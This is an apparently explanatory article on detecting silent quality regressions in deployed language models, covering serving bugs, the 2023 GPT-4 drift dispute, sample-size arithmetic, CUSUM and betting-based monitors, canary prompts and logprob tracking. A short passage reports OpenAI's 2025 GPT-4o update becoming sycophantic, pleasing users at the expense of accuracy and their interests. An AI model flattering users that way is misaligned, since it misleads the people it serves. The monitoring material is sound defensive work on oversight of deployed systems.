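# Detecting silent behavioral regressions in deployed language models

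## What counts as a silent behavioral regression

A silent behavioral regression is an unintended change that makes a deployed language model's responses worse without raising an error or being announced. Anthropic's Claude models had one in late August 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that some people who asked Claude a question in English may have seen the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" in the middle of the answer. By the usual measures of a web service, such a request succeeded, because the system received text and returned a reply without crashing.

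Companies that run language models as online services often change them, usually without changing the product's name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has served several versions of its model under the identifier "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. Someone who sends the same question to the same service in spring and in autumn may therefore be using two different systems, with no easy way to tell whether the second is as good as the first.

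### From a message to a reply

The software around the model, called the harness, adds several things to a user's message: a system prompt (standing instructions from the provider), descriptions of any tools the model may use, the earlier turns of the conversation, and settings such as how long the model should reason before it answers. The harness sends all of this to the provider's servers, where routing software picks a machine. The machine splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Each pass produces a probability for every token that could come next, and sampling code draws one of them. Anthropic's servers use "top-p" sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws at random from those. The machine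 adds the new token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

A change can enter this path at three layers. The first is the trained weights. In April 2025 OpenAI released a retrained GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that was sycophantic, meaning it tended to please users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. The second is the serving stack, which is the hardware, compilers, routing and sampling code that turn weights into replies. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, each with its own optimizations, so several implementations of one model have to produce matching results. The stray Thai came from this layer. The third is the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how its coding agent, Claude Code, got worse for many users in spring 2026 although the weights and the serving stack were sound.

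Faults in the serving stack can make a model much less accurate. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. A mistake in how vLLM handled attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a standard benchmark by nearly 30% without an error or a warning. Asked for the total of a sandwich order, the model answered $29 under a reference program and $100 under vLLM. The developers spent months on wrong diagnoses.

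Gu and colleagues studied 70 resolved reports of silent errors in vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was a loss of accuracy in text that looked valid. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) classified 102 bugs with unexpected output, and garbled characters were the most common type, at 36%. The two studies use different categories. Both draw on faults that someone noticed and reported, so they probably overstate the share of conspicuous ones.

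Abraham and Bucknall divide the layers differently. They group system prompts and routing in a "system layer" and reserve a "surface layer" for matters such as differences between a chatbot and the programming interface (API) through which developers reach the same model. That division suits a study of disclosure. For detection, the harness needs a separate layer, because a test sent directly to the API exercises the weights and the serving stack but skips the harness.

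### The four conditions

The change must be unintended, meaning that the provider did not intend the effect, even if it released the update deliberately. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update on purpose but did not intend the flattery that resulted, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The change must also be for the worse, by some standard of good behavior. It must raise no error, because timeouts and failure codes count as outages, for which engineers already have good tools. Finally, it must be unannounced, meaning that nobody has told users to expect the effect, even if a release note promised general improvements.

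Silent behavioral regression differs from two related terms. Abraham and Bucknall use "silent update" for any undisclosed change that materially affects what users get, whether welcome or unwelcome. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses "disposition drift" for a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. A silent behavioral regression may affect either a disposition of that kind or the quality of the model's work.

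### Hard cases

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. Its tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and it explained its reasons in a dialog in the product. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent, and on April 7 Anthropic reversed the decision. This was a deliberate trade-off that Anthropic disclosed, so it fails two of the four conditions. A user who dismissed the dialog would have had much the same experience as with a bug, and a test that compares quality before and after would flag either, but with a deliberate change the provider already knows the cause.

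A change of tone is harder to classify because some users will like it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default cannot suit all of the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week, and the small group who tried the GPT-4o update before its general release seemed to like it. If user preference were the only standard, the update would have counted as an improvement on the evidence OpenAI then had. It was a regression because the company's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. A change that no standard covers, such as replies merely becoming chattier, is not a regression.

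A fault that affects one request in a hundred still qualifies, because the definition sets no minimum share. Such a fault barely changes the average. If the success rate on the affected requests falls from 80% to 40%, the overall rate falls from 80% to 79.6%. Yet if the fault strikes requests independently, a user who sends 70 requests has about an even chance of meeting it at least once ($1 - 0.99^{70} \approx 0.51$). Real faults may not strike independently. In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic initially sent about 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers, and the routing was "sticky", so a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. A fault like this gives a few users many bad replies and doesn't affect the rest.

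In the last case nothing has happened to the system at all: the user's own tasks have become harder. Let $q_1(x)$ and $q_2(x)$ be the quality of the system's work on task $x$ in an earlier and a later period, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the mixes of tasks that people bring in each. The change in average quality that users experience is

$$E_{D_2}[q_2] - E_{D_1}[q_1] = E_{D_2}[q_2 - q_1] + \left(E_{D_2}[q_1] - E_{D_1}[q_1]\right).$$

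The first term on the right is the change in the system, and the bracket is the change in the tasks. The bracket can be large even when the system has not regressed. Suppose a system succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If the share of hard tasks rises from a fifth to a half, the share of the time it satisfies a user falls by 12 points, from 82% to 70%.

People's growing familiarity with a model can have a similar effect. When users complained that GPT-4 was getting worse, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2023) thought it more likely that they were noticing more of its flaws now that the novelty had worn off. Complaints can also have a mix of causes. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported that the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had found no single large fault to explain the complaints, only shifts in behavior over time and smaller concrete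 problems. Willison (2026), however, judged similar complaints about Claude Code to be "grounded in real problems". Separating the two terms of the equation requires holding the tasks fixed.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task in the October 2023 revision of the paper was to decide, with step-by-step reasoning, whether a number was prime, for 500 primes and 500 composites. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, close to chance, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to about 4 because the June version left out the requested reasoning and gave only an answer, nearly always that the number was composite. On 50 easy programming problems, the share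 of GPT-4's replies that ran unmodified and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%.

The first version of the paper, in July, tested only primes and did not check whether the code was correct. Many readers took it as proof that GPT-4 was losing its abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, called this a misreading, because the results showed only a change in behavior (what a model does in response to a particular prompt), not in capability (what it is able to do). Models acquire capabilities in pre-training, which is so expensive that developers never repeat it for a given model, but the cheaper fine-tuning that follows can bring capabilities out or suppress them. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always "composite". They thought neither version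 actually carried out the divisions. Because the original test used only primes, the change in guessing looked like a collapse in mathematical ability.

On code, the revised paper supports the critics. Once Chen and colleagues removed the text around the programs, 70% of the June version's solutions passed, against 52% of the March version's. GPT-4 was writing better code, but inside formatting marks that stopped it from running. The results on prime numbers support the critics less clearly. A model that always guessed "prime" would score 50% on the balanced set, and the March version scored 84%. The difference may come from the choice of composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even, while Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30. The March version could apparently identify the easy composites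 when it reasoned in writing. Without the instruction to reason, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so roughly three quarters of the 33-point drop is associated with the June version no longer reasoning in writing.

In October 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that there was no evidence of degraded capability, but that users needed slightly different prompts to elicit it. They had acknowledged from the start that this could hurt users just as much as lost capability, since a carefully developed prompt might stop working overnight. A silent behavioral regression can therefore be a change in how the model responds to prompts or a loss of capability, and the distinction matters mainly for choosing a fix. Their argument covers only fine-tuning. A serving fault like the one in vLLM corrupts the computation itself, so a better prompt is unlikely to restore the lost accuracy.

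Not every difference in the 2023 results counts against the newer version. The June GPT-4 directly answered 5% of sensitive questions, down from 21%. Chen and colleagues suspected that the cause was a stronger safety layer, which OpenAI would have added on purpose. One of them, James Zou, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were getting better or worse.

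A measure of change cannot settle that either. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines the drift between consecutive versions $t$ and $t+1$ as

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_x[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)],$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the kind of outcome version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering or declining. A value above zero only marks out requests for inspection, since the new outcomes may be better. Compared by the answers themselves, GPT-4's two versions disagreed on 12.2% of questions from a US medical licensing exam, while accuracy fell by just 4.2 points, from 86.6% to 82.4%. If $a$ is the share of questions that went from right to wrong and $b$ the share that went the other way, then $a - b = 4.2$ and $a + b \leq 12.2$, so at most 8.2% of the answers got worse and at most 4.0% got better. Some disagreement is mere chance. On an opinion survey, Chen and colleagues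 found that GPT-3.5 disagreed with itself on 2.8% of questions when they ran the March version twice, and on 7.0% for the June version, against 27% between versions.

### What service monitoring misses

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends that engineers who run large web services monitor four standard quantities: latency (how long a request takes), traffic, errors, and saturation (how full the machines are). Software can count explicit failures where requests enter the system. A reply with a success status code but the wrong content is an implicit failure, which only an end-to-end test of the service can reveal. Such a test is easy to write for a web page because the engineer knows what the page should contain. But a language model can give many acceptable answers to one question and may word them differently each time, so the test has to determine whether each answer is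 acceptable.

Standard monitoring sometimes picks up some effect of the change. When GPT-4's replies to the prime-number questions shrank to four characters, they must also have become much quicker to produce, which would look like an improvement on a latency graph.

Providers therefore test the replies themselves at several stages of an update. In an offline evaluation, engineers run the new model on a prepared set of tasks outside the live service and score the results. A canary release gives the new version to a small share of the traffic first. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial and time-limited deployment together with its evaluation. An A/B test randomly assigns real users to the old or new version and compares the groups. OpenAI compares them by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A canary prompt, which is unrelated to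 a canary release, is a fixed prompt that someone inside or outside the company sends to the live model repeatedly to notice when the replies change. If a fault is found, the provider can return the service to an earlier version, which is called a rollback. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took around 24 hours.

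## How much data it takes to see a small change

A model that succeeds on 80% of tasks may score 83% on one test of 100 tasks and 76% on the next, even though nothing has changed. Scores on a test of that size have a standard deviation of 4 points, so a fall in the true success rate from 80% to 77% would be hard to distinguish from chance. A larger test can reveal the fall, and a short formula gives the required size in advance.

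### Sources of noise

The sampling code draws each token at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Tasks also differ in difficulty, so one set of 100 tasks will give a different score from another set of 100. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two effects prediction noise and data noise. If $s$ is the score on task $x$, say 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the total variance is the sum of the two:

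$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \operatorname{Var}_x\big(E[s \mid x]\big) + E_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(s \mid x)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the data noise and the second is the prediction noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. The data noise is then 1/12 and the prediction noise 1/6, so two thirds of the variance comes from the random draws. On real tests, Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that the prediction noise usually exceeded the data noise.

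The arithmetic on the servers also adds noise, even at a "temperature" of 0. Temperature controls how randomly the sampling code picks tokens. At 0 the code always picks the most likely one, so the same prompt would always get the same reply if the arithmetic never varied. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and receiving 80 different replies.

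The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its long sums. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token probabilities on a busy server and on a quiet one. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply can then differ too. All 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

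Thinking Machines Lab removed the effect by rewriting the low-level programs, called kernels, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical. With the new kernels, a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26 to serve 1,000 short requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the serving program SGLang adopted the same approach. Most live services still have the noise, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that successive requests are also likely to reach different chips.

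Even where temperature 0 makes replies repeatable, it is a poor way to make a test more precise. A model that solves one task 60% of the time and another 40% of the time will, at temperature 0, tend to solve the first every time and never solve the second. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the data noise, from 1/12 to 1/4, and running the same tasks again cannot reduce it. The test would also no longer use the settings that users get.

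### The sample size for two success rates

Suppose a team runs $n$ tasks on the old version of a system and $n$ other tasks on the new one, with one answer per task. If the true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

At a significance level of 5%, the team declares a change when the scores differ by more than 1.96 standard errors. Two identical versions will differ by that much in 5% of comparisons. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. For a power of 80%, the true difference $\delta = p_1 - p_2$ has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because a normally distributed result has an 80% chance of falling no more than 0.84 standard errors below its mean. Setting $\delta = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE$ and solving for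 $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{\delta^2},$$

which is a special case of a formula that Miller derives for evaluations. For a fall from 80% to 77%, the bracket is 0.337 and $\delta^2$ is 0.0009, so the team needs about 2,900 trials per version. It will still miss the fall one time in five. Because $\delta$ enters as a square, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many trials.

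### Faults that affect part of the traffic

Many faults affect only some requests. The table uses a hypothetical fault that lowers the success rate from 80% to 40% on the requests it affects. The shares of traffic affected are taken from Anthropic's routing error of August 2025.

| Requests in the test that meet the fault | Success rate in the test | Fall | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 79.68% | 0.32 points | about 247,000 |
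| 16% | 73.6% | 6.4 points | about 680 |
| All (faulty servers only) | 40% | 40 points | about 20 |

At 1,000 trials a day, a team would take about eight months to collect 247,000. Nearly 2,000 of those trials would run on faulty servers, a hundred times as many as the team would need to detect the fault by testing those servers alone. But the average mixes them with 245,000 trials on healthy servers, whose chance variation obscures the fault's effect. The required number of trials is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the share of traffic affected.

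A team can therefore detect the change with much less data by testing each group of servers separately instead of testing the average. It doesn't know which group is faulty, so it has to test them all, and with many tests it needs a stricter threshold for each. Suppose there are 125 equal groups, each with 0.8% of the traffic. If the team divides the 5% significance level by 125, it needs about 48 trials per version for each group, or 6,000 per version in all, which is about a fortieth of what the pooled test needs. Usually only the provider can do this, because an outside customer can't choose which server answers.

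Splitting trials by server helps only if the fault affects some servers more than others. A fault that affects one language or subject may be spread evenly across all servers, and the team then has to split its trials by language or subject. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a loss of quality confined to a single topic. Whether a strong grading model checked 10%, 20% or 30% of the replies, a monitor that kept a separate tally for each topic detected the milder version of this loss, while one that pooled all topics never did.

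### Reusing the same tasks

Running the same tasks on both versions also reduces the number of trials needed. A task that is hard for the old version is probably hard for the new one too, and subtracting one result from the other cancels out that shared difficulty. For scores of 0 and 1, the variance of the paired difference is $d - \delta^2$, where $d$ is the share of tasks on which the two results differ and $\delta$ is the difference in success rates. Two versions with success rates of 80% and 77% would disagree on about 34% of tasks if their results were unrelated. If they disagree on only 12%, the number of tasks needed falls from about 2,900 to about 1,040.

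The team can reduce the noise further by collecting several answers to each task and averaging them. Wang gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them. Without pairing or averaging, two models have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging brings this down to 8 points, and the two together to between 2 and 4. Miller's general formula shows why they work well in combination:

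$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\big(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\big)}{\delta^2}.$$

The two $z$ values are the 1.96 and 0.84 from the earlier calculation. $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per task from versions A and B, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the prediction noise of a single answer from each. The remaining term, $\omega^2$, measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from task to task. Pairing reduces $\omega^2$, and averaging over several answers per task reduces the other two terms. When A and B are the same model on two different days, $\omega^2$ is zero unless something has changed, so nearly all of the noise is the kind that averaging reduces.

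Repeated answers to one task are not a substitute for more tasks, however, because they share that task's difficulty. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, suppose a team collects 29 answers to each of 100 tasks. If it treats the 2,900 answers as independent, it will calculate a standard error of 0.9 points for the average score. The correct figure is 3.0 points, about the same as with one answer to each of 280 tasks.

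The choice of tasks adds no noise if the team only wants to know whether the system has changed on these 100 tasks, and each repeated answer adds information. To estimate how much worse the system has become for users in general, the larger standard error applies because the 100 tasks are only a sample. Repeating these tasks will not reveal a fault that doesn't affect them.

The same problem arises whenever trials come in related groups, which statisticians call clusters. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Using Anthropic's models, Miller found that the standard error on DROP was 1.34 points after accounting for the clusters, compared with 0.44 when treating the questions as independent. Offsetting a standard error three times as large would take about nine times as many questions. Live traffic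 has clusters too. Under sticky routing like Anthropic's, the precision of an estimate depends more on the number of users affected than on the number of requests.

### Testing every day

A 5% risk of a false alarm is acceptable for a single test. But a team that runs an independent test every day for a month has a 79% chance ($1 - 0.95^{30}$) of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Engineers who investigate such alarms and find nothing may stop taking later ones seriously.

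Tests that reuse old data have the same problem. Li examined the common practice of retesting the most recent scores at the 5% level each time a new score arrives. This raised a false alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing the 5% by 30 keeps the risk for the whole month below 5%, but about doubles the number of trials needed each day. The more tests there are, the stricter the threshold has to be. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 model services every hour, so tests at the 5% level would have produced about 230 false alarms a day. They reported a change only when their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also passed a fixed minimum. A threshold that high avoids most false alarms but misses small shifts.

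Testing each day's scores separately also wastes information, because a small drop that lasts two weeks affects the scores on every one of those days. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the monitoring of deployed models as change-point detection, which aims to detect a lasting shift as soon as possible while limiting false alarms.

### The CUSUM chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, goes back to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, builds it up in steps, which for a fall in a daily score are these:

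1. Express the day's score $X_t$ as a shortfall in standard deviations, $z_t = (\mu_0 - X_t)/\sigma$, where $\mu_0$ is the average score of the healthy system and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a day's score.
2. Subtract an allowance $k$, equal to half the fall that the team wants to catch. On healthy days the result is then negative on average.
3. Add the result to a running total, and return the total to zero if it becomes negative: $C_t = \max(0,\ C_{t-1} + z_t - k)$.
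4. Raise an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$.

With 178 trials a day and a healthy success rate of 80%, the daily standard deviation is 3 points. To catch a fall of 3 points, the team sets $k = 0.5$ and might choose $h = 5$. Suppose the scores on seven successive days are 77, 80, 74, 77, 75.5, 74 and 75.5. The running total is then 0.5, 0, 1.5, 2, 3, 4.5 and 5.5, which triggers the alarm on the seventh day. A chart that judged each day separately, with an alarm threshold of three standard deviations, would not have triggered because no score fell below 71.

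*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives average times to an alarm for a CUSUM with these settings and a second total for detecting rises. A healthy system sets off a false alarm about once in 465 days. A lasting shift of one standard deviation takes 10.4 days to detect, compared with 43.9 for the chart that treats each day separately. That chart is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, at 2.0 days compared with 2.6, so engineers often run both.

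Raising the limit $h$ makes false alarms rarer but increases detection lag, the time between the start of a fault and its recognition. In Bourazas's table for a one-sided chart with $k = 0.5$, raising $h$ from 2.2 to 5.1 lengthens the average time between false alarms from 50 days to 1,000. The average time to detect a fall of one standard deviation rises only from about 5 days to about 10, by an approximation that Bourazas also gives.

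These figures assume that the team knows the healthy average and that each day's score is independent of the last. If the scores come from live traffic, slow changes in what users ask for can make successive days' scores correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, a chart designed for one false alarm every 200 days produces one every 38. The usual remedy is to fit a statistical model that predicts each day's score from earlier ones and apply the chart to the prediction errors.

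### Tests valid at any stopping time

A CUSUM chart will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines the stronger guarantee of an anytime-valid test as a limit $\alpha$ on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. The team can therefore look at the results after every trial and stop at any time.

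One way to build such a test, which Li uses, works like a series of bets against the claim that the system is healthy. Let $q_0$ be the healthy success rate. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each trial, chooses a stake $\lambda$ on the basis of earlier results only. The trial's score $X$, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then multiplies the wealth by

$$1 + \lambda\,(q_0 - X).$$

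Failures increase the wealth and successes reduce it. If the true success rate is $q_0$, the factor averages 1, and if the rate is higher, it averages less, so no choice of stakes increases the wealth on average while the system is healthy. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of the wealth ever reaching $1/\alpha$ to at most $\alpha$. To keep the probability of a false alarm to at most 5%, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20.

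Suppose $q_0$ is 80% and the gambler always stakes 0.1875, the best choice against a fall to 77%. Each failure multiplies the wealth by 1.15 and each success by 0.9625. A hundred trials with 20 failures therefore multiply the wealth by 0.77, and a hundred with 23 failures multiply it by 1.31. If the success rate is 77% from the beginning, the wealth reaches 20 after about 1,100 trials on average. For a fall to 40%, with the best stake for it, about 8 trials are enough.

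The guarantee can make detection slow if the fault comes late. After 10,000 healthy trials at the fixed stake, the gambler would have almost nothing left and would need nearly 11,000 faulty trials to reach 20. A CUSUM avoids this by resetting to zero whenever its score would turn negative. In Li's version, the stake depends on earlier results and shrinks when they show no sign of a fall, which limits the losses. A team can also restart the test periodically with a wealth of 1, but it must then divide the 5% false-alarm limit among the restarts.

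Li compared the two kinds of method on scores from a language model that grades other models' replies, after replacing the grader with another version. The betting test detected the replacement in all 60 runs at its main settings. A carefully calibrated Page–Hinkley detector, a close relative of the CUSUM, stayed within its false-alarm limit but detected the replacement only 8% of the time. This is a single comparison, and Li invented one of the methods. The result is consistent with the theorem, cited by Bourazas, that no chart detects a shift of known size faster on average than a CUSUM tuned to that shift with the same false-alarm rate. The theorem assumes that the team knows how the scores behave before and after the change, which is rarely true of a team watching for unknown faults.

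If an alarm triggers a larger test rather than a rollback, a team can tolerate more false alarms and set a lower threshold. Li's monitor automates this step. A cheap grader scores every reply, and the monitor also sends a growing share of replies to an expensive grader as the wealth approaches the alarm level. In a simulation, this cost 21% to 28% as much as sending every reply to the expensive grader, but the alarm came later.

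## Canary prompts and tests for any change in output

The tests above all require a score, so someone first has to decide what makes a reply good. A team can skip that decision by regularly sending the model a fixed prompt, called a canary prompt, and comparing the replies. If this week's replies differ from last week's by more than chance can explain, something in the system has changed.

The tester first chooses one or more prompts and fixes the settings, such as the temperature and maximum reply length. While the service seems healthy, the tester sends each prompt many times and stores the replies as a baseline. A program then sends the same prompts on a schedule, such as hourly, and compares the new replies with the baseline.

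The baseline can be permanent or rolling. A permanent baseline reveals slow drift, because small differences add up over the months, but the tester has to record a new one after every accepted update. A rolling baseline, such as the previous day's replies, updates automatically, but it can miss a decline spread over many weeks because each day's replies differ little from the last. Neither reveals a fault that was present when recording began.

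### Three ways to compare replies

The simplest comparison is an exact match, which checks whether the new reply is identical to the stored one. It fails because an unchanged service often returns different replies to the same prompt, sometimes even at temperature 0. At higher temperatures, two long replies almost never match, whether or not the model has changed.

Exact matching at temperature 0 can also miss real changes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that these replies depend only on which token is most likely at each step. If a token's probability falls from 90% to 60%, the text stays the same because that token still ranks first, but users at ordinary temperatures will get a different token four times as often.

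A two-sample test allows for this variation by checking whether the baseline replies and the new replies could have come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is that $P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$ for every prompt $x$ and reply $y$, where $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the old system gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the new system. A rejection means that the two systems behave differently, but it does not show which is better.

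A graded score indicates which version is better. The tester marks each reply as right or wrong and compares the success rates before and after the change. This method misses any change in output that doesn't affect the marks, and it usually takes many questions. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that ran part of a standard benchmark on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day, and its developer stopped running it after 40 days.

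### Model Equality Testing

A two-sample test on text needs some way to measure how far apart two sets of replies are. Gao and colleagues use a kernel, which is a function that gives a similarity score to any two replies. Theirs goes through the two replies position by position and counts the positions where both have the same token. From these scores they calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

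$$\text{MMD} = E[k(y, y')] + E[k(z, z')] - 2\,E[k(y, z)].$$

Here $k$ is the kernel, $y$ and $y'$ are two replies from the old system, and $z$ and $z'$ are two from the new one, all to the same prompt. The formula adds the average similarity among old replies to the average similarity among new replies, then subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new replies. If the systems are identical, all three averages are equal and the result is zero, apart from chance variation.

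Suppose the old system replied "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the new one replied "the dog sat" and "a dog sat". The two replies from each system match in two word positions. The four pairs from different systems match in two, one, one and zero positions, an average of one. The estimated MMD is $2 + 2 - 2 \times 1 = 2$. A kernel that counted only identical replies as matches would give an estimate of zero, because all four replies differ.

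A permutation test checks whether such a value is larger than chance would produce. The tester pools all the replies, divides them at random into two new groups of the same sizes, and calculates the MMD again. The tester repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of random divisions that give a value at least as large as the real one. The four replies above can be split into pairs in only two other ways, and both give −1. The real division gives the largest of the three values, but with so few replies, it had a one-in-three chance of doing so by luck.

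Gao and colleagues measured the test's power by comparing original models with copies they had altered. Each model continued 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, for up to 50 tokens. Some copies were quantized, meaning their weights had fewer digits, which saves memory and computing time. Others had a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. With an average of ten replies per prompt, or 250 from each version, the test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% significance level. Its power was much lower against the mildest quantization, from 32 bits per weight to 16.

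The test also detected fine-tuning on material unrelated to the Wikipedia snippets it used as prompts. After Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, was fine-tuned with a single pass through 1,000 examples of computer code, the test detected the change more than half the time. Fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model uses for every subject, so a canary prompt doesn't have to concern the subject that changed.

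In the summer of 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses where nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. They compared each endpoint with a copy run from those weights, so the audit tested whether the company served the published model, not whether its service had changed over time. An endpoint failed if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version, at the 1% level, in at least half of ten repeated tests. Eleven of the 31 failed. Auditing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost at most a dollar.

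All four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon's failed the test. Every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. Perplexity's replies varied less than those of the original model. On the Wikipedia prompts, the output of its Llama-3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, is a co-founder of Together AI, and says that no audited company saw the results before publication.

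These results depend heavily on who serves the model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited 24 endpoints of unofficial resellers, which offer cheaper access to well-known models. Eleven failed an identity check, and three more differed substantially from the official service. The proportion is higher than in 2024, but this doesn't show a trend because the companies are of a different kind.

### Tracking log probabilities

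Some services return logprobs, the logarithms of the model's highest token probabilities at each position, along with the text of a reply. Logprobs carry far more information than the text, which shows only the sampled tokens. Suppose a change raises one token's probability from 50% to 51%. A tester who sees only the text needs about 39,000 replies from each version to detect the change with 80% power, by the formula for comparing two proportions. The same change shifts the token's logprob by about 0.02. If that logprob normally fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 16 replies from each version are enough.

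The method of Chauvin and colleagues, logprob tracking, uses almost the smallest request possible. The prompt is the letter "x", and the reply is a single token with the logprobs of the 5 to 20 likeliest candidates. These values fluctuate slightly between identical requests, for the reasons of rounding and batching already described, so the method compares averages:

1. Send the prompt $N$ times in each of two periods and record the logprobs.
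2. List every token that appears in any reply. If a token is missing from a reply's list, give it the lowest logprob on that list, since its true value cannot be higher.
3. For each token $i$, calculate its average logprob in the earlier period, $\bar a_i^{(1)}$, and in the later one, $\bar a_i^{(2)}$.
4. Average the absolute differences over all $m$ tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|.$$

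5. Obtain a p-value with a permutation test, by shuffling the $2N$ replies between the two periods.

For example, if three tokens have average logprobs of −0.40, −1.60 and −3.00 in one week and −0.45, −1.50 and −3.30 in the next, the differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, and $S$ is 0.15. If only one shuffle in a hundred gives a value that high, the p-value is 0.01.

To compare detection methods, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 variants of a model by fine-tuning it on 1 to 512 examples, setting some of its weights to zero, or adding random noise to the weights. The changes range in steps from large to very small. They applied the benchmark to five open models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that comparing the original with a variant gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself.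 The AUC is 0.5 for a method that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect method.

| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
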